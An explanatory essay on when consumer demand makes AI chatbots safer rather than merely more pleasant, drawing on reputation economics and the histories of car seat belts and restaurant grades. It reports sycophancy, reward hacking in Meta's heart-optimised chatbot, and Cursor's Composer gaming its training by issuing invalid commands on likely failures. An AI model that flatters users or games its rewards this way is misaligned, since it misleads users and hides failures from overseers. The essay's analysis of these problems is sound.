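# When consumer demand makes AI safer and when it only makes it more pleasant

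## What does an AI product's buyer see, and what counts as safety?

Consumer demand is one of the forces that shape how artificial intelligence (AI) systems behave, alongside law, professional norms and the developers' own principles. Companies such as OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic revise their chatbots often, partly according to which versions people choose, rate highly and come back to. This pressure tends to improve whatever customers notice and care about. How much safer it makes the systems depends on how much of their safety customers can notice, and on who bears the consequences when that safety fails.

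Suppose a payroll clerk with eight months of savings asks a chatbot whether she should quit her job to sell houseplants by monthly subscription. She needs $3,000 a month to live on, each box would make her $6 in profit, and eleven friends have said they would sign up. The chatbot could praise her courage, call the idea a fresh take on a growing market and offer to draft her resignation letter. Or it could calculate that she would need 500 subscribers, point out that only eleven people have shown interest, and suggest trying the idea at weekends before she gives notice. She would probably enjoy the first answer more, but the second is likelier to keep her out of debt.

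A safety property is a feature of an AI system's behaviour that lowers the chance of harm to its user or to others. Palatability is how pleasant and acceptable a system seems in use, whether or not it is safe. The praise makes the first answer palatable, and the arithmetic gives the second a safety property. An answer can have both, because a chatbot can deliver the arithmetic kindly. It can also have neither. If the chatbot declines to discuss the plan because the question sounds like a request for regulated financial advice, it annoys the clerk and leaves her just as likely to resign. Declining a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one is called over-refusal.

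The flattering answer is an example of sycophancy, which means agreeing with, flattering or validating a user more than the facts or the user's interests warrant. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) quotes a popular earlier definition that covers only answers that side with a user's beliefs over the truth. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, add social sycophancy, in which the system affirms the user's actions and self-image. In their example, a user writes that she thinks she did something wrong, and the chatbot contradicts her but still tells her what she hoped to hear, that she did nothing wrong.

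Sycophancy is hard to identify by its wording because, as *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) points out, politeness, empathy and rapport take the same outward forms. A better detector of warm phrases would therefore not help until someone had decided where legitimate support ends. In the houseplant example, the calculation with 500 subscribers settles that question, but there would be no such calculation if the clerk had asked whether she was right to skip her sister's wedding.

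### How demand reaches a model

When people cancel subscriptions or businesses decline to renew contracts, a company loses revenue and learns that something is wrong, but seldom what. Companies also watch retention, the share of users who come back within a day, week or month. For more detail, they run A/B tests, in which randomly chosen users get different versions and the company compares their ratings and usage. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes giving a candidate model to a small number of users before release and looking at thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use.

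Developers use A/B tests to choose between models that already exist. Demand also influences models earlier, during training, through preference data, which records the answers people chose or rated highly. Developers turn this data into a reward signal that scores the model's answers. By OpenAI's account, the model writes responses to a prompt, the reward signals score them, and an update makes responses like the higher-scoring ones more likely. The company combines several signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their relative weights shape the model's behaviour.

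Suppose the clerk taps the thumbs-up under the flattering answer. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* allows the company to train on the entire conversation once she does, even if she had opted out of training. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* describes a similar policy, under which the company keeps the whole conversation for up to five years and may train on it after separating it from her user ID. OpenAI has also used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal in their own right. The best-known case is an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which it withdrew within days.

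In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta describe in unusual detail how they took the next steps with a signal similar to the thumbs-up, the heart that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to a reply. Only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages receive a heart. The researchers gathered a million examples, selected so that a tenth had hearts, and trained a second, smaller model to estimate the chance that a given reply would earn one. This second model, called a reward model, can score replies that no user has seen.

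The team then trained three versions of the chatbot. Reward models built on expert annotators' judgements scored all three for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and safety (weight 0.3). The predicted-heart score had a weight of 0 in the first version, 0.1 in the second and 0.3 in the third. For each training prompt, the chatbot produced four replies, and the team used the best-scoring one to update it. After thousands of these steps, Meta tested the three versions on real users, with at least a million prompts each. Hearts rose by 9.7% in the second version and 28% in the third. The starting rate was one heart per thousand replies, so the 28% rise amounts to about 280 extra hearts per million replies. Everyone who used the third version got the changed personality, including the great majority who never click the heart.

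The chatbot's personality did change. Han and colleagues describe its tone as more positive and "bubbly", with the largest gains in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Some of the change was plainly an unintended result of using hearts as the signal. People tend to leave a heart as they end a chat, so messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely to receive one. In the most heavily optimised version, the share of replies with that word rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. At worst, the chatbot repeatedly said goodbye to someone who had not left. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means that a model raises its score in a way its designers did not want.

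The safety results were mixed. The reward model sometimes gave proper refusals low scores, because people rarely send a heart to a chatbot that has turned them down, and it was poor at telling factual replies from false ones. The average helpfulness score fell by 16% in the third version. But the rate of safety violations on test prompts rose only from 11.4% to 12.8% in the second version and was 12.7% in the third, so tripling the weight on hearts did not raise it further. The separate safety score may have limited the increase, and a company that trained on hearts alone would not have had that protection.

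Meta had a commercial reason for choosing hearts. In its data, users whose share of hearts on the first day was ten percentage points higher had 8% better odds of still being active in the second week. The same increase in thumbs-up was associated with 5% better odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% worse odds. These are correlations, and people who already liked the product may have been more likely both to click and to return.

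A company can judge its model by what users do instead of what they click. Cursor, which makes an AI programming tool, scores its Composer model on signals such as how customers respond to its edits. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes turning those responses into rewards and shipping a new version as often as every five hours. In an A/B test, the share of edits that stayed in the customer's code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Cursor reports that the same approach led its autocomplete model to make 21% fewer suggestions, which users accepted at a 28% higher rate. Programmers run the code, so their behaviour is much better evidence of whether the work was any good than a heart on a piece of career advice.

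### Who the customers are

"The user" covers people with different kinds of leverage. *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026) reports that ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users in early December 2026 and more than 100 million paying subscribers, including both individuals and businesses. Roughly eleven in twelve users pay nothing, but they still matter to OpenAI because they provide clicks and an audience for advertising. In October, The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* put the number of advertisers above 100,000. Advertisers want attention and presumably want to avoid being associated with a scandal, but they do not depend on ChatGPT's answers.

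Business customers are close to the reverse of free users, because they pay but OpenAI does not train on their conversations unless they opt in. A bank therefore influences the product through its contract, while free users do so through the thumbs-up button. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* links the company's growth partly to demand for its enterprise products. Advertising, by comparison, was running at $3 billion a year, or about $750 million a quarter, just after the Cyber Monday sales, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). The balance between business customers and free users can shift. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants Workers Focused on Revenue Growth Ahead of IPO* (2026) describes a reported push for short-term revenue over a larger user base, which would presumably favour whoever pays.

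An AI product can also affect people who neither buy nor use it. If the clerk resigns, her husband has to cover the mortgage. If a swindler uses a chatbot to write convincing fake bank letters, the recipients lose money, though the swindler may be fully satisfied with the product. Economists call these effects externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on people outside the sale.

### What a buyer can judge, and when

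Economists sort the qualities of a product by when a buyer can judge them. She can judge a search quality before purchase, an experience quality only after use, and a credence quality often not even then. Phillip Nelson introduced the first two categories in 1970. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, illustrate them with clothes, which a shopper can inspect, and wine, which she has to drink. Darby and Karni (1973) added the third in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, whose typical example was the repair trade. A motorist whose car runs again may never learn whether it needed the new part. As Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020) explain, the seller of a credence good is an expert, and the customer often cannot verify what she received even after consuming it. Chiu and Karni (2020), in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*,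 conclude from a formal model that fraud persists in such markets despite competition.

A chatbot has qualities of all three kinds. Its price is a search quality, and a free tier lets people sample its manner before they pay. Whether its spreadsheet formula works is an experience quality. Whether its career advice was sound is usually a credence quality. If the clerk stays in payroll, she will never know how well she would have done selling houseplants.

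The table below combines this question with the one about externalities. Its last column lists predictions to test against the evidence.

| Property | Can the buyer observe it? | Does the buyer bear the harm? | Predicted effect of demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politeness | Yes, in every answer | Yes | Strong support |
| Refusal of obvious abuse | Yes | Partly; many victims are outsiders | Support from customers who dislike scandal, little from the person refused |
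| Data security | Rarely, until a leak | Largely | Weak, stronger after a known leak |
| Accuracy on checkable tasks | Yes, after use | Mostly | Strong support |
| Calibration | Only over many answers | Mostly | Weak |
| Resistance to sycophancy | Seldom | Mostly, and often late | Weak or perverse |
| Honest reporting of failed work | Only by checking the work | Mostly, and often late | Weak, stronger where buyers check |
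| Avoiding harm to third parties | Seldom | No | Little, or perverse |

Several of these placements are debatable. Politeness barely counts as a safety property, although a chatbot that insults a distressed person can do damage. The table includes it as the easy case, because if demand failed to produce even politeness, the reasoning behind the whole table would be doubtful. Refusal of obvious abuse is harder to place, because the person who is refused is the one customer who did not want the refusal. The marked-down refusals at Meta are consistent with this. Any demand for refusals has to come from everyone else, such as parents, employers and advertisers who would leave a product known for helping with abuse.

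Calibration is the match between how confident a system sounds and how often it is right. If a chatbot says it is 90% sure of each of twenty answers and is well calibrated, about eighteen will be right. If it is actually right 70% of the time, about fourteen will be. To notice the difference, a user would have to record all twenty answers and check whether each was right, which hardly anyone does. Users also have trouble seeing the benefit of abstention, which is when a system declines to answer because it does not know. A user notices that she got no answer, but she never sees the mistake the system would have made by answering.

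Checking for failed work requires the buyer to do the labour she paid to avoid. Training can also hide failures from the company that makes the product. Jackson and colleagues write that Cursor at first discarded training examples in which Composer had issued an invalid command. The model then learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, since those attempts never earned a bad score. The engineers noticed this and began counting invalid commands as failures. A customer who couldn't see the training data would have had a harder time noticing the problem.

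There is direct evidence for the "seldom" beside sycophancy. Cheng and colleagues had people discuss personal conflicts with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic version of a chatbot and then describe it in their own words. Those who got the sycophantic version used words such as "objective" and "fair" about as often as those who got the other version. They could read everything the chatbot wrote and still could not detect the sycophancy. The researchers suggest that preferences could shift once people can see the flattery, much as people stop trusting a friend whose praise turns out to be insincere.

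## Under what conditions does a market supply safety?

If the clerk cannot tell sound advice from flattery, a developer that works hard to provide sound advice will struggle to charge her more for it. Economists have studied this problem since 1970, mainly with used cars, repair shops and household appliances in mind. Their models show the conditions a seller needs before paying for a quality that buyers cannot see.

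### When good and bad look alike

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, describes a market in which each seller knows the quality of his own goods and buyers know only the average. In a dollar version of his example, used cars are worth between $0 and $2,000 to their owners, with every value equally common, and each car is worth 50% more to a buyer. If buyers could also judge each car, all the cars would be sold. But at a price of $1,000, only owners who value their cars at less than that will sell. The average car on offer is then worth $500 to its owner and $750 to a buyer, so nobody will pay $1,000. If the price drops to $750, owners of the better cars withdraw them, the average remaining car is worth $562.50 to a buyer, and again nobody buys. The same thing happens at every price, so no cars are sold, even though trading would have created an average of $500 of value per car.

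The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001) singled out this article when it gave Akerlof a share of that year's economics prize. Markets for used cars do exist, but Akerlof chose the example for its simplicity and did not claim it was realistic. His general point is that when buyers judge goods by their average quality, most of the reward for good quality goes to sellers as a group and little to the seller who provided it.

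An AI developer decides how good its product will be, unlike the owner of a used car. Suppose two chatbots look alike, and one developer spends $2 more per customer per month on testing and safeguards. Customers who can't tell the two apart will pay the same for both, so the careful developer earns $2 less per customer each month. It can recover the money only if customers eventually learn the difference and act on it.

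How soon customers learn of a difference between products depends on which of the categories defined by Nelson and by Darby and Karni it falls into. A seller can fool a customer once about an experience quality, which she can judge after using the product, before she can switch sellers. It may fool her for years about a credence quality, which is hard to judge even after use.

### What a good reputation has to be worth

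In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) examine how far the threat of losing customers can replace courts and regulators. They assume that no one enforces contracts, that managers place no value on honesty, and that a firm that cheats one customer loses all of them in the next period. Even this threat fails if competition has pushed the price down to the cost of production, because a firm that earns no profit on future sales loses nothing when they stop. Customers get high quality only if they pay a continuing premium, which Klein and Leffler compare to protection money.

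A simple version of the argument shows how large the premium has to be. A developer earns a margin of *m* dollars per customer per month and could save *s* dollars of that customer's monthly cost by cutting safety work. In any month, customers discover the cut with probability *q*, and if they do, they all leave for good. The developer discounts future income at a rate of *r* a month. A margin of *m* every month, starting next month, is then worth *m*/*r* today, so at a rate of 1% a margin of $1 a month is worth $100. Cutting safety for one month brings in *s* now and creates a probability *q* of losing *m*/*r*. Staying safe therefore pays if *q* × *m*/*r* is at least *s*, or, rearranged:

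*m* ≥ *r* × *s* / *q*

The same condition applies to a developer considering a permanent cut to safety, since it faces the same choice every month. Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, derives the same ratio. In his basic model, the margin must be at least the interest rate times the saving. When buyers may fail to observe true quality, he divides the interest rate by the chance that they observe it. He uses a safety feature as his example of an attribute that buyers find hard to detect even after purchase.

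With a saving of $2 and a discount rate of 1% a month, the required margins are as follows.

| Monthly chance of discovery (*q*) | Average time to discovery | Required margin per customer per month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 month | $0.02 |
| 0.01 | 100 months, or about 8 years | $2 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 months, or about 83 years | $20 |

Almost any business could meet the first requirement, which corresponds to a coding assistant whose faulty code crashes the first time someone runs it. The last requirement might correspond to a chatbot that sounds slightly too sure of its medical answers. A $20-a-month service could meet that requirement only if it cost nothing to run.

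A company loses less money when a free user leaves than when a paying user does. At $3 billion a year, OpenAI's advertising brings in about 23 cents a month for each non-paying weekly user of ChatGPT. If all of that were margin, and discovery took 100 months on average, the fear of losing those users would deter only safety cuts that saved less than 23 cents per user per month. The amounts in the table are illustrative, and the real saving per free user may well be below 23 cents.

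### What happens when the assumptions fail

The required margin depends heavily on the assumption that discovery ends all sales. If a scandal drives away only a tenth of the customers, the required margin is ten times as high, so the $2 in the second row becomes $20. If everyone leaves but comes back after a year, it is about $18. If customers don't mind the harm, perhaps because it falls on strangers, discovery costs the developer nothing and no margin is high enough.

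Klein and Leffler acknowledge that customers talk to each other less than their model assumes. New customers haven't heard about past cheating, and old ones forget it. Both make cheating more profitable and raise the premium needed to deter it. Delay has a similar effect. Shapiro's *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation* (1982) concludes that reputation can work only imperfectly because it rewards good quality with a lag. If discovery is certain but takes five years, the developer can cut safety throughout that time, and the margin needed to dissuade it rises from 2 cents to about $1.63.

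A developer's incentive to provide quality also depends on how long it expects to stay in business and how fast it is growing. If everyone knows the date of its last sale, it has no reason to provide quality on that day. Customers will then pay only for low quality that day, which removes the reason to provide quality the day before, and so on back to the present. Uncertainty about the date prevents this, but a short expected life still weakens the incentive. A developer that sees a 2% chance each month of losing its customers anyway, perhaps to a rival's better model, needs about three times the margin. Growth strengthens the incentive because it increases the future business at risk. If the developer's customers increase by 0.5% a month, the required margin falls by about half.

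So far *s* has been a saving on safety work, but it can also include extra revenue. If a more flattering chatbot saves its developer $2 per customer and brings in another $3 because people use it more, *s* is $5 instead of $2, and the required margin is two and a half times as high. People probably also find it harder to recognise flattery as a fault when they enjoy it, which lowers *q*. These two effects are why the table of predictions in the previous section labels resistance to sycophancy "perverse" and data security only "weak".

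A legal minimum standard reduces *s* instead. The published version of Shapiro's article, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (1983), studies how such a standard affects prices. A firm that abandons quality can fall only as far as the minimum, so a higher minimum leaves it less to gain and reduces the premium customers need to pay. If a rule eliminated $1.50 of the $2 saving, the required margins in the table would all fall by three quarters. People who would have preferred something cheaper and worse are worse off. Shapiro's 1980 analysis nonetheless finds that the best standard excludes some products that some customers want.

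### Effort moves to what someone measures

Even a developer with a valuable reputation has to decide which kinds of quality to work on. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, study an employee with several duties, only some of which the employer can measure. They begin with a dispute about paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill pupils for the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. In the model, the opponents are right whenever the duties compete strongly enough for time and attention.

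For example, suppose an engineering team divides its time between making answers that users rate highly and making answers accurate in ways users cannot check. The company pays a bonus for each hour's worth of improvement in ratings. It pays nothing for accuracy, but the team cares about accuracy and finds an hour spent on it as rewarding as a bonus of 6. The work is tiring, and the burden of one more hour on either task equals the hours already spent on that task plus half the hours spent on the other. The team adds hours to each task until the burden of another hour equals the reward. An hour on ratings is worth 1 to users, and an hour on hidden accuracy is worth 3.

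| Bonus for ratings | Hours on ratings | Hours on accuracy | Total hours | Value to users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| 6 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| 9 | 8 | 2 | 10 | 14 |
| 12 | 12 | 0 | 12 | 12 |

When the bonus is 9, for example, another hour on ratings adds a burden of 8 plus half of 2, or 9, and another hour on accuracy adds 2 plus half of 8, or 6. As the bonus rises from 3 to 12, the team doubles its hours and ratings climb, but users lose a third of the value. A manager who saw only hours and ratings would conclude that the bonus had worked.

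The loss depends on the numbers in the example. If accuracy were worth only twice as much per hour as ratings, users would be equally well off in every row. If work on one task made the other easier, for instance because complaints led engineers to hidden errors, a larger bonus would increase work on both. Han and colleagues' experiment at Meta looks more like the table, because helpfulness fell in the version that put the most weight on hearts. It fell even though helpfulness, unlike accuracy in this example, was measured and rewarded separately.

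Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that if an unmeasured task is indispensable, the best linear contract can be a fixed wage with no bonus. In their example, a homeowner can measure a builder's punctuality but not his courtesy or attention to detail. The result holds only if the builder will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus. They also recommend putting measurable and unmeasurable tasks into separate jobs where possible. Managers at an AI company could apply both ideas by giving user ratings little weight in training and by making accuracy the responsibility of people whose pay does not depend on ratings. Customers cannot do the same, because they cannot agree as a group to stop rewarding the pleasantness they notice.

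### Which customers a company listens to

All the difficulties so far come from customers' ignorance. Spence showed in 1975 that a monopolist can choose the wrong quality even when customers are fully informed. The monopolist judges an improvement by how much more it can charge without losing customers, which depends on those who are close to leaving. The price does not reflect how much everyone else values the improvement.

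Suppose a chatbot costs $5 a month per customer to run and has 100 customers. Thirty casual users would pay at most $20 a month, and seventy heavy users would pay at most $24. The company charges $20, keeps everyone and makes a monthly profit of $1,500. A new safeguard would add $2 a month to the cost of each customer. It is worth $1 to each casual user and $3 to each heavy user, or $2.40 on average, so customers as a whole would gain more than it costs. But with the safeguard, the company could either charge $21 and keep everyone or charge $27 and keep only the heavy users. Its profit would be $1,400 either way, so it does better to leave the safeguard out.

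The bias reverses if the wavering customers are the ones who worry most about safety, as they might be after a well-publicised failure. The company may then spend more on safety than its average customer thinks worthwhile. Sibly (2003), in *Quality, Monopoly and Efficiency*, argues that models of this type specify consumers' preferences incompletely, so the direction of the bias in any real market has to be established by evidence. AI companies face a very similar problem when they test their products. An A/B test that measures retention detects a change's effect only on users whom it persuades to stay or leave. It misses any benefit, however large, that a safer version would bring to a loyal user who would have stayed with either.

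A regulator who wanted to correct the company's choice would need to know the average value of quality to all customers, which Spence identifies as hard to determine. Companies can avoid part of the problem by selling different versions to different people. If the safeguard were an option at $3 a month, the heavy users could buy it and the casual users could decline. This works only if the safeguard protects nobody but the buyer and she knows what it is worth to her.

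### The conditions for AI developers

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) applies the economics of product safety to AI companies. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who were all at OpenAI when they wrote it, argue that market forces favour responsible development when a company knows how safe its systems are and customers can find out too, either before release or from the harm that follows. Customers must also prefer the safer product strongly enough to pay more for it or to avoid the alternative. The company must expect to deal with the same customers and regulators for long enough to care about its reputation.

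They think several of these conditions are weaker in AI than in most industries. Customers cannot inspect a neural network, just as passengers cannot inspect aviation software. Customers could punish a company after a failure, but some failures might be irreversible. The company may not know the risks either, because researchers struggle to explain a network's decisions and cannot test every possible input. The reputation formula leaves out this last problem because it assumes that a developer knows when it is cutting safety. A developer that sincerely overrates its safeguards does not know it is making that choice, so a larger margin will not correct its mistake.

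Many of the people AI harms are also not its customers. Askell and colleagues give the example of software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend before trial. Public authorities buy it, but defendants suffer if it is biased. Rapid progress could weaken customers' influence further, because a company that suddenly leapt years ahead could gain an advantage worth far more than its customers' approval. Askell and colleagues treat such a leap as a hypothesis and acknowledge that being first may confer little advantage, in which case companies have less reason to rush safety work.

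The paper mostly treats companies as driven only by profit, but it describes this as an implausible worst case, since the people who run and staff AI companies care about what their products do. It also discusses why drug companies, which gain from reaching the market early, do not all race to the bottom on safety. Its most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market forces together make those companies bear more of the cost of failures. The paper's argument is theoretical and predates the mass market for chatbots, and it includes no measurements of how AI customers behave.

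### How hidden quality can become visible

Customers may well be better protected than this suggests. In the reputation formula, *q* is the chance that customers in general find out, which can be high even when each one is very unlikely to notice anything. Suppose each customer has a one in 100,000 chance per month of catching a fault and proving it to others. The chance that anyone does so in a given month is about 1% with 1,000 customers and almost 100% with a million, so the required margin falls from $2 to about 2 cents. A chatbot with a billion users has many potential witnesses, but this helps only if some of them can spot the fault and the others hear about it and care.

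Outside reviewers can find faults, such as poor calibration, that ordinary users would almost never detect. A reviewer can ask a chatbot thousands of questions with known answers in an afternoon and compare its stated confidence with how often it is right. Once she publishes the results, customers can look up a quality they could hardly judge for themselves before they subscribe. Software is easier to test this way than surgery or car repair because the reviewer can repeat the same case as often as she likes. Her tests have to cover what matters, since developers will otherwise improve their scores and neglect whatever isn't tested.

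Frequent purchases also help. Klein and Leffler expect reputation to protect customers most cheaply when they buy often, because a cheating firm then loses their business sooner. Someone who uses a chatbot daily and pays monthly has far more chances to leave than someone who buys a washing machine every ten years. Another remedy is the guarantee, which Akerlof notes transfers the risk of poor quality from buyer to seller. Shapiro uses the washing machine to show the limits of guarantees, since one that lasts a year does little to protect the buyer over the remaining nine.

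Brands extend the same protection to people who buy only occasionally. Akerlof observes that chain restaurants in the United States tended to be on highways between cities, where few customers were local. A traveller who will never return to a particular restaurant can still punish the chain by avoiding its other branches. Similarly, when a company sells many products, a failure in one can lose it customers for the others. Suppose a customer brings in a margin of $2 a month from a chatbot and $18 from the same company's email, storage and other services. If a scandal over the chatbot would make her drop all of them, the company stands to lose $20 a month, which is enough for the hardest row of the table.

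High margins attract new competitors, but Klein and Leffler argue that customers who understand the incentives will distrust a price too low to keep a firm honest. Instead of cutting prices further, firms compete by spending on things that lose their value if the brand collapses, such as advertising, an expensive sign or a carpet cut to fit one shop. This spending gives a firm a reason to protect its reputation. Equipment can do the same if its owner cannot resell it for what it cost, and a trained AI model may be an example. A developer could therefore be losing money after training costs and still have a great deal to lose from a scandal, because it cannot recover those costs by closing down.

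People sometimes pay for this kind of assurance. Klein and Leffler cite figures from 1978 in which unbranded products had 7% of the market for ordinary aspirin but only 1% for children's aspirin. Many parents who thought all aspirin was the same apparently still paid extra for a brand when buying it for their children. By analogy, customers might pay more for a reliable chatbot for medical questions than for one that writes birthday poems. Klein and Leffler assume only that experience leads shoppers to behave roughly as if they knew the theory, even if they couldn't explain it. It is much less certain that people who use a free chatbot treat its price as a warning.

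Customers can also judge a seller by its incentives. *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* (1997) shows that honest treatment can be an equilibrium even when customers cannot tell what service they needed, because they can infer from prices and market shares whether cheating would pay. A mechanic who earns the same from an inspection whatever he finds has little reason to invent a fault. A chatbot company that charges a flat subscription gains less from keeping someone talking than one that sells advertising by the minute. Chiu and Karni, using a different model of a market for expert services, find that fraud persists despite competition. Together, the results suggest that competition alone does not determine whether sellers are honest, and that a lot depends on what customers can observe about them.

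Expert buyers can protect customers who know less. A hospital or bank can test a model on its own cases, employ specialists to interpret the results and refuse to buy until the developer fixes a fault. If the developer sells the same model to everyone, individual subscribers also benefit from that scrutiny. *High and Declining Prices Signal Product Quality* (1991) describes a related benefit. A firm may at first have to charge an inefficiently high price to show that its product is good, but this distortion shrinks as more buyers become informed. Individual subscribers are less certain to benefit when a developer can tell its customers apart, because it could give the hospital a carefully tested version and everyone else the version users like most.

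## What did buyers of cars, meals, cigarettes and medical care reward?

Older markets provide some evidence on two questions that the models of reputation do not settle: how much real customers care about safety, and what happens when somebody tries to show them how safe a product is. Ford advertised seat belts in 1956, and Los Angeles introduced hygiene grades for restaurant windows in 1998. Cigarette companies sold filters and "light" brands to worried smokers, and American health plans use patient satisfaction to judge their doctors.

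### Cars: did safety sell?

In September 1955 Ford launched its new models with an advertising campaign about surviving crashes. According to Ronan's *Seat Belts* (1979), a history written for the US road-safety agency, the company raised its advertising budget by 30%, to about $21.8 million, and set aside a third of it for safety. Every car had stronger door latches and a steering wheel that gave way slowly under the driver's weight. Lap belts and dashboard padding were optional and cost $25 together. By the next summer Ford's advertisements no longer mentioned safety. The campaign did not increase sales, and many in the industry concluded that "Safety doesn't sell," according to The Henry Ford museum's page *1956 Ford Ad, "You'll Be Safer in a '56 Ford!"*

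The orders suggest otherwise. By Ford's count, one buyer in seven chose belts and 45% chose padding, though another count that Ronan cites puts belts at 11%. Only 6% of Ford's customers had ordered tinted glass, and 4% power steering, in those options' first years on sale. Power steering presumably cost much more than a belt, so the comparison slightly favors belts. But Ford had clearly underestimated demand. It suddenly needed 1,000 buckles a day from suppliers used to making about 50 a month, and it could not keep its dealers stocked.

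Many other drivers disliked seat belts. *The Greatest Show of Love* (University of Illinois Archives, 2022) describes customers removing them from their cars "in droves" and believing it was better to be thrown clear of a crash. Researchers at Cornell University had already found that being thrown out more than doubled the risk of significant injury.

Ford's total sales rule out a disaster, but they fit a modest gain or a modest loss from the safety campaign about equally well. The company's share of new registrations rose from 27.6% in 1955 to 28.4% in 1956, while General Motors (GM) stayed at 50.8%. Ford's factory sales fell by 25.5%, slightly less than the whole industry's 26.6%. Mac's Motor City Garage's *1956 Ford Lifeguard Design, Pioneer in Auto Safety* likewise finds little evidence that the campaign drove customers away. GM had restyled its Chevrolets that year and Ford had barely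 changed its cars, so holding steady may have been an achievement. Some Ford officials thought the campaign had sold 200,000 extra cars.

Ford's executives blamed poor sales for ending the campaign. Critics, including the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, blamed pressure from GM, whose executives reportedly feared that talk of collisions would put people off buying any car. If Nader was right, customers' indifference to safety had little to do with the campaign's end.

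Demand for seat belts had brought dozens of new manufacturers into the business, but the customers who did want belts could not tell good ones from bad ones. Early in 1956 the testing organisation Consumers Union bought 39 brands and put them through tests devised at Cornell. Buckles broke, stitching tore and brackets ruptured, and 26 brands failed. The failures included belts that carmakers offered as options on Chevrolets, Pontiacs, Studebakers and Packards.

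The prospect of regulation influenced Ford even in 1956, when no federal law required belts. Robert McNamara, who ran the Ford division, had won over his colleagues partly by warning that the government would step in if the industry did nothing. Ford also made the new latches and steering wheels standard, so they protected buyers who had never thought about safety. Cornell's researchers later found that the new features had cut door openings by up to 60% and chest injuries by half. The optional belts protected far fewer people, since only about 5% to 7% of that year's American car buyers bought them. The federal government made belts compulsory in new cars from 1968. Ronan estimates that the ten-year delay caused 200,000 deaths, but he assumes that belts would have halved road deaths from the start, which would have required nearly everyone to have and wear them.

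Buyers in 1956 also had no way to compare how different cars performed in a crash. The US government began publishing crash-test results for individual models in 1979. Cars became safer over the following decades, but legal standards also tightened, so it is hard to say how much the ratings contributed. A later test gives clearer evidence because no law required cars to pass it. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, began rating cars on a crash that strikes only the front corner on the driver's side, and manufacturers redesigned their cars to do well. In 2016 the institute ran the same crash on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had earned its top rating on the driver's side, and only one would have earned that rating on the passenger's side.

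### Restaurants: a grade in the window

Los Angeles County had inspected restaurants for years without requiring them to show customers the results. In November 1997 a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy kitchens, and two months later inspectors began issuing grade cards. Scores of 90 to 100 earned an A, 80 to 89 a B, and 70 to 79 a C. Some cities in the county made restaurants post the card immediately, while others at first let owners choose whether to post it.

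Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, used this change to study how customers respond when a hidden quality becomes visible. They combined the results of every inspection from 1996 to 1998 with confidential tax records of individual restaurants' revenue. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not respond to changes in its hygiene score. Once posting was compulsory, restaurants with an A took in 5.7% more revenue than before the cards, or nearly $15,000 a year for an average restaurant. Those with a B took in 0.7% more and those with a C 1% less. So customers had cared about hygiene all along, or at least were ready to care once they could see a grade.

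Restaurants' average scores rose from about 75 to about 90 over the three years, although much of the rise came from changes in how inspectors calculated them. Jin and Leslie attribute an increase of 4.4 points to compulsory cards and 3.3 points to voluntary ones. The Transparency Policy Project reports that the share of restaurants with an A grew from 58% when the programme began to 83% by 2003.

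Some of the improvement in scores probably came from lenient grading. The distribution of scores was smooth before the cards were introduced, but afterwards it had a large spike at exactly 90, the minimum for an A. Jin and Leslie think this happened mainly because inspectors overlooked a small violation when a restaurant was a point or two short of an A. The grades were also fairly coarse. A restaurant that lost five points for keeping food at the wrong temperature and five more for badly washed utensils still got an A, and its customers could not tell it from one with a perfect score.

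To check whether kitchens really had become safer, Jin and Leslie compared hospital admissions for food-borne illness in Los Angeles with those in the rest of California, and with admissions for other digestive disorders. They concluded that compulsory grade cards had reduced food-borne admissions by about 20%. Governments from New York to South Korea later adopted restaurant grades. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) reports that officials and commentators cited the health finding in 61% of the policy debates it identified.

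Ho and colleagues attributed the fall instead to the fading of a salmonella outbreak, which had begun to subside before the cards arrived. The outbreak hit Southern California in the mid-1990s and was one of the largest in the state's history. Contaminated eggs from a single large ranch apparently caused most of it. Illness followed almost the same course in neighbouring Orange County, which never graded its restaurants.

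| Year | Salmonella cases per 100,000, Los Angeles | Salmonella cases per 100,000, Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 (first year of cards) | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

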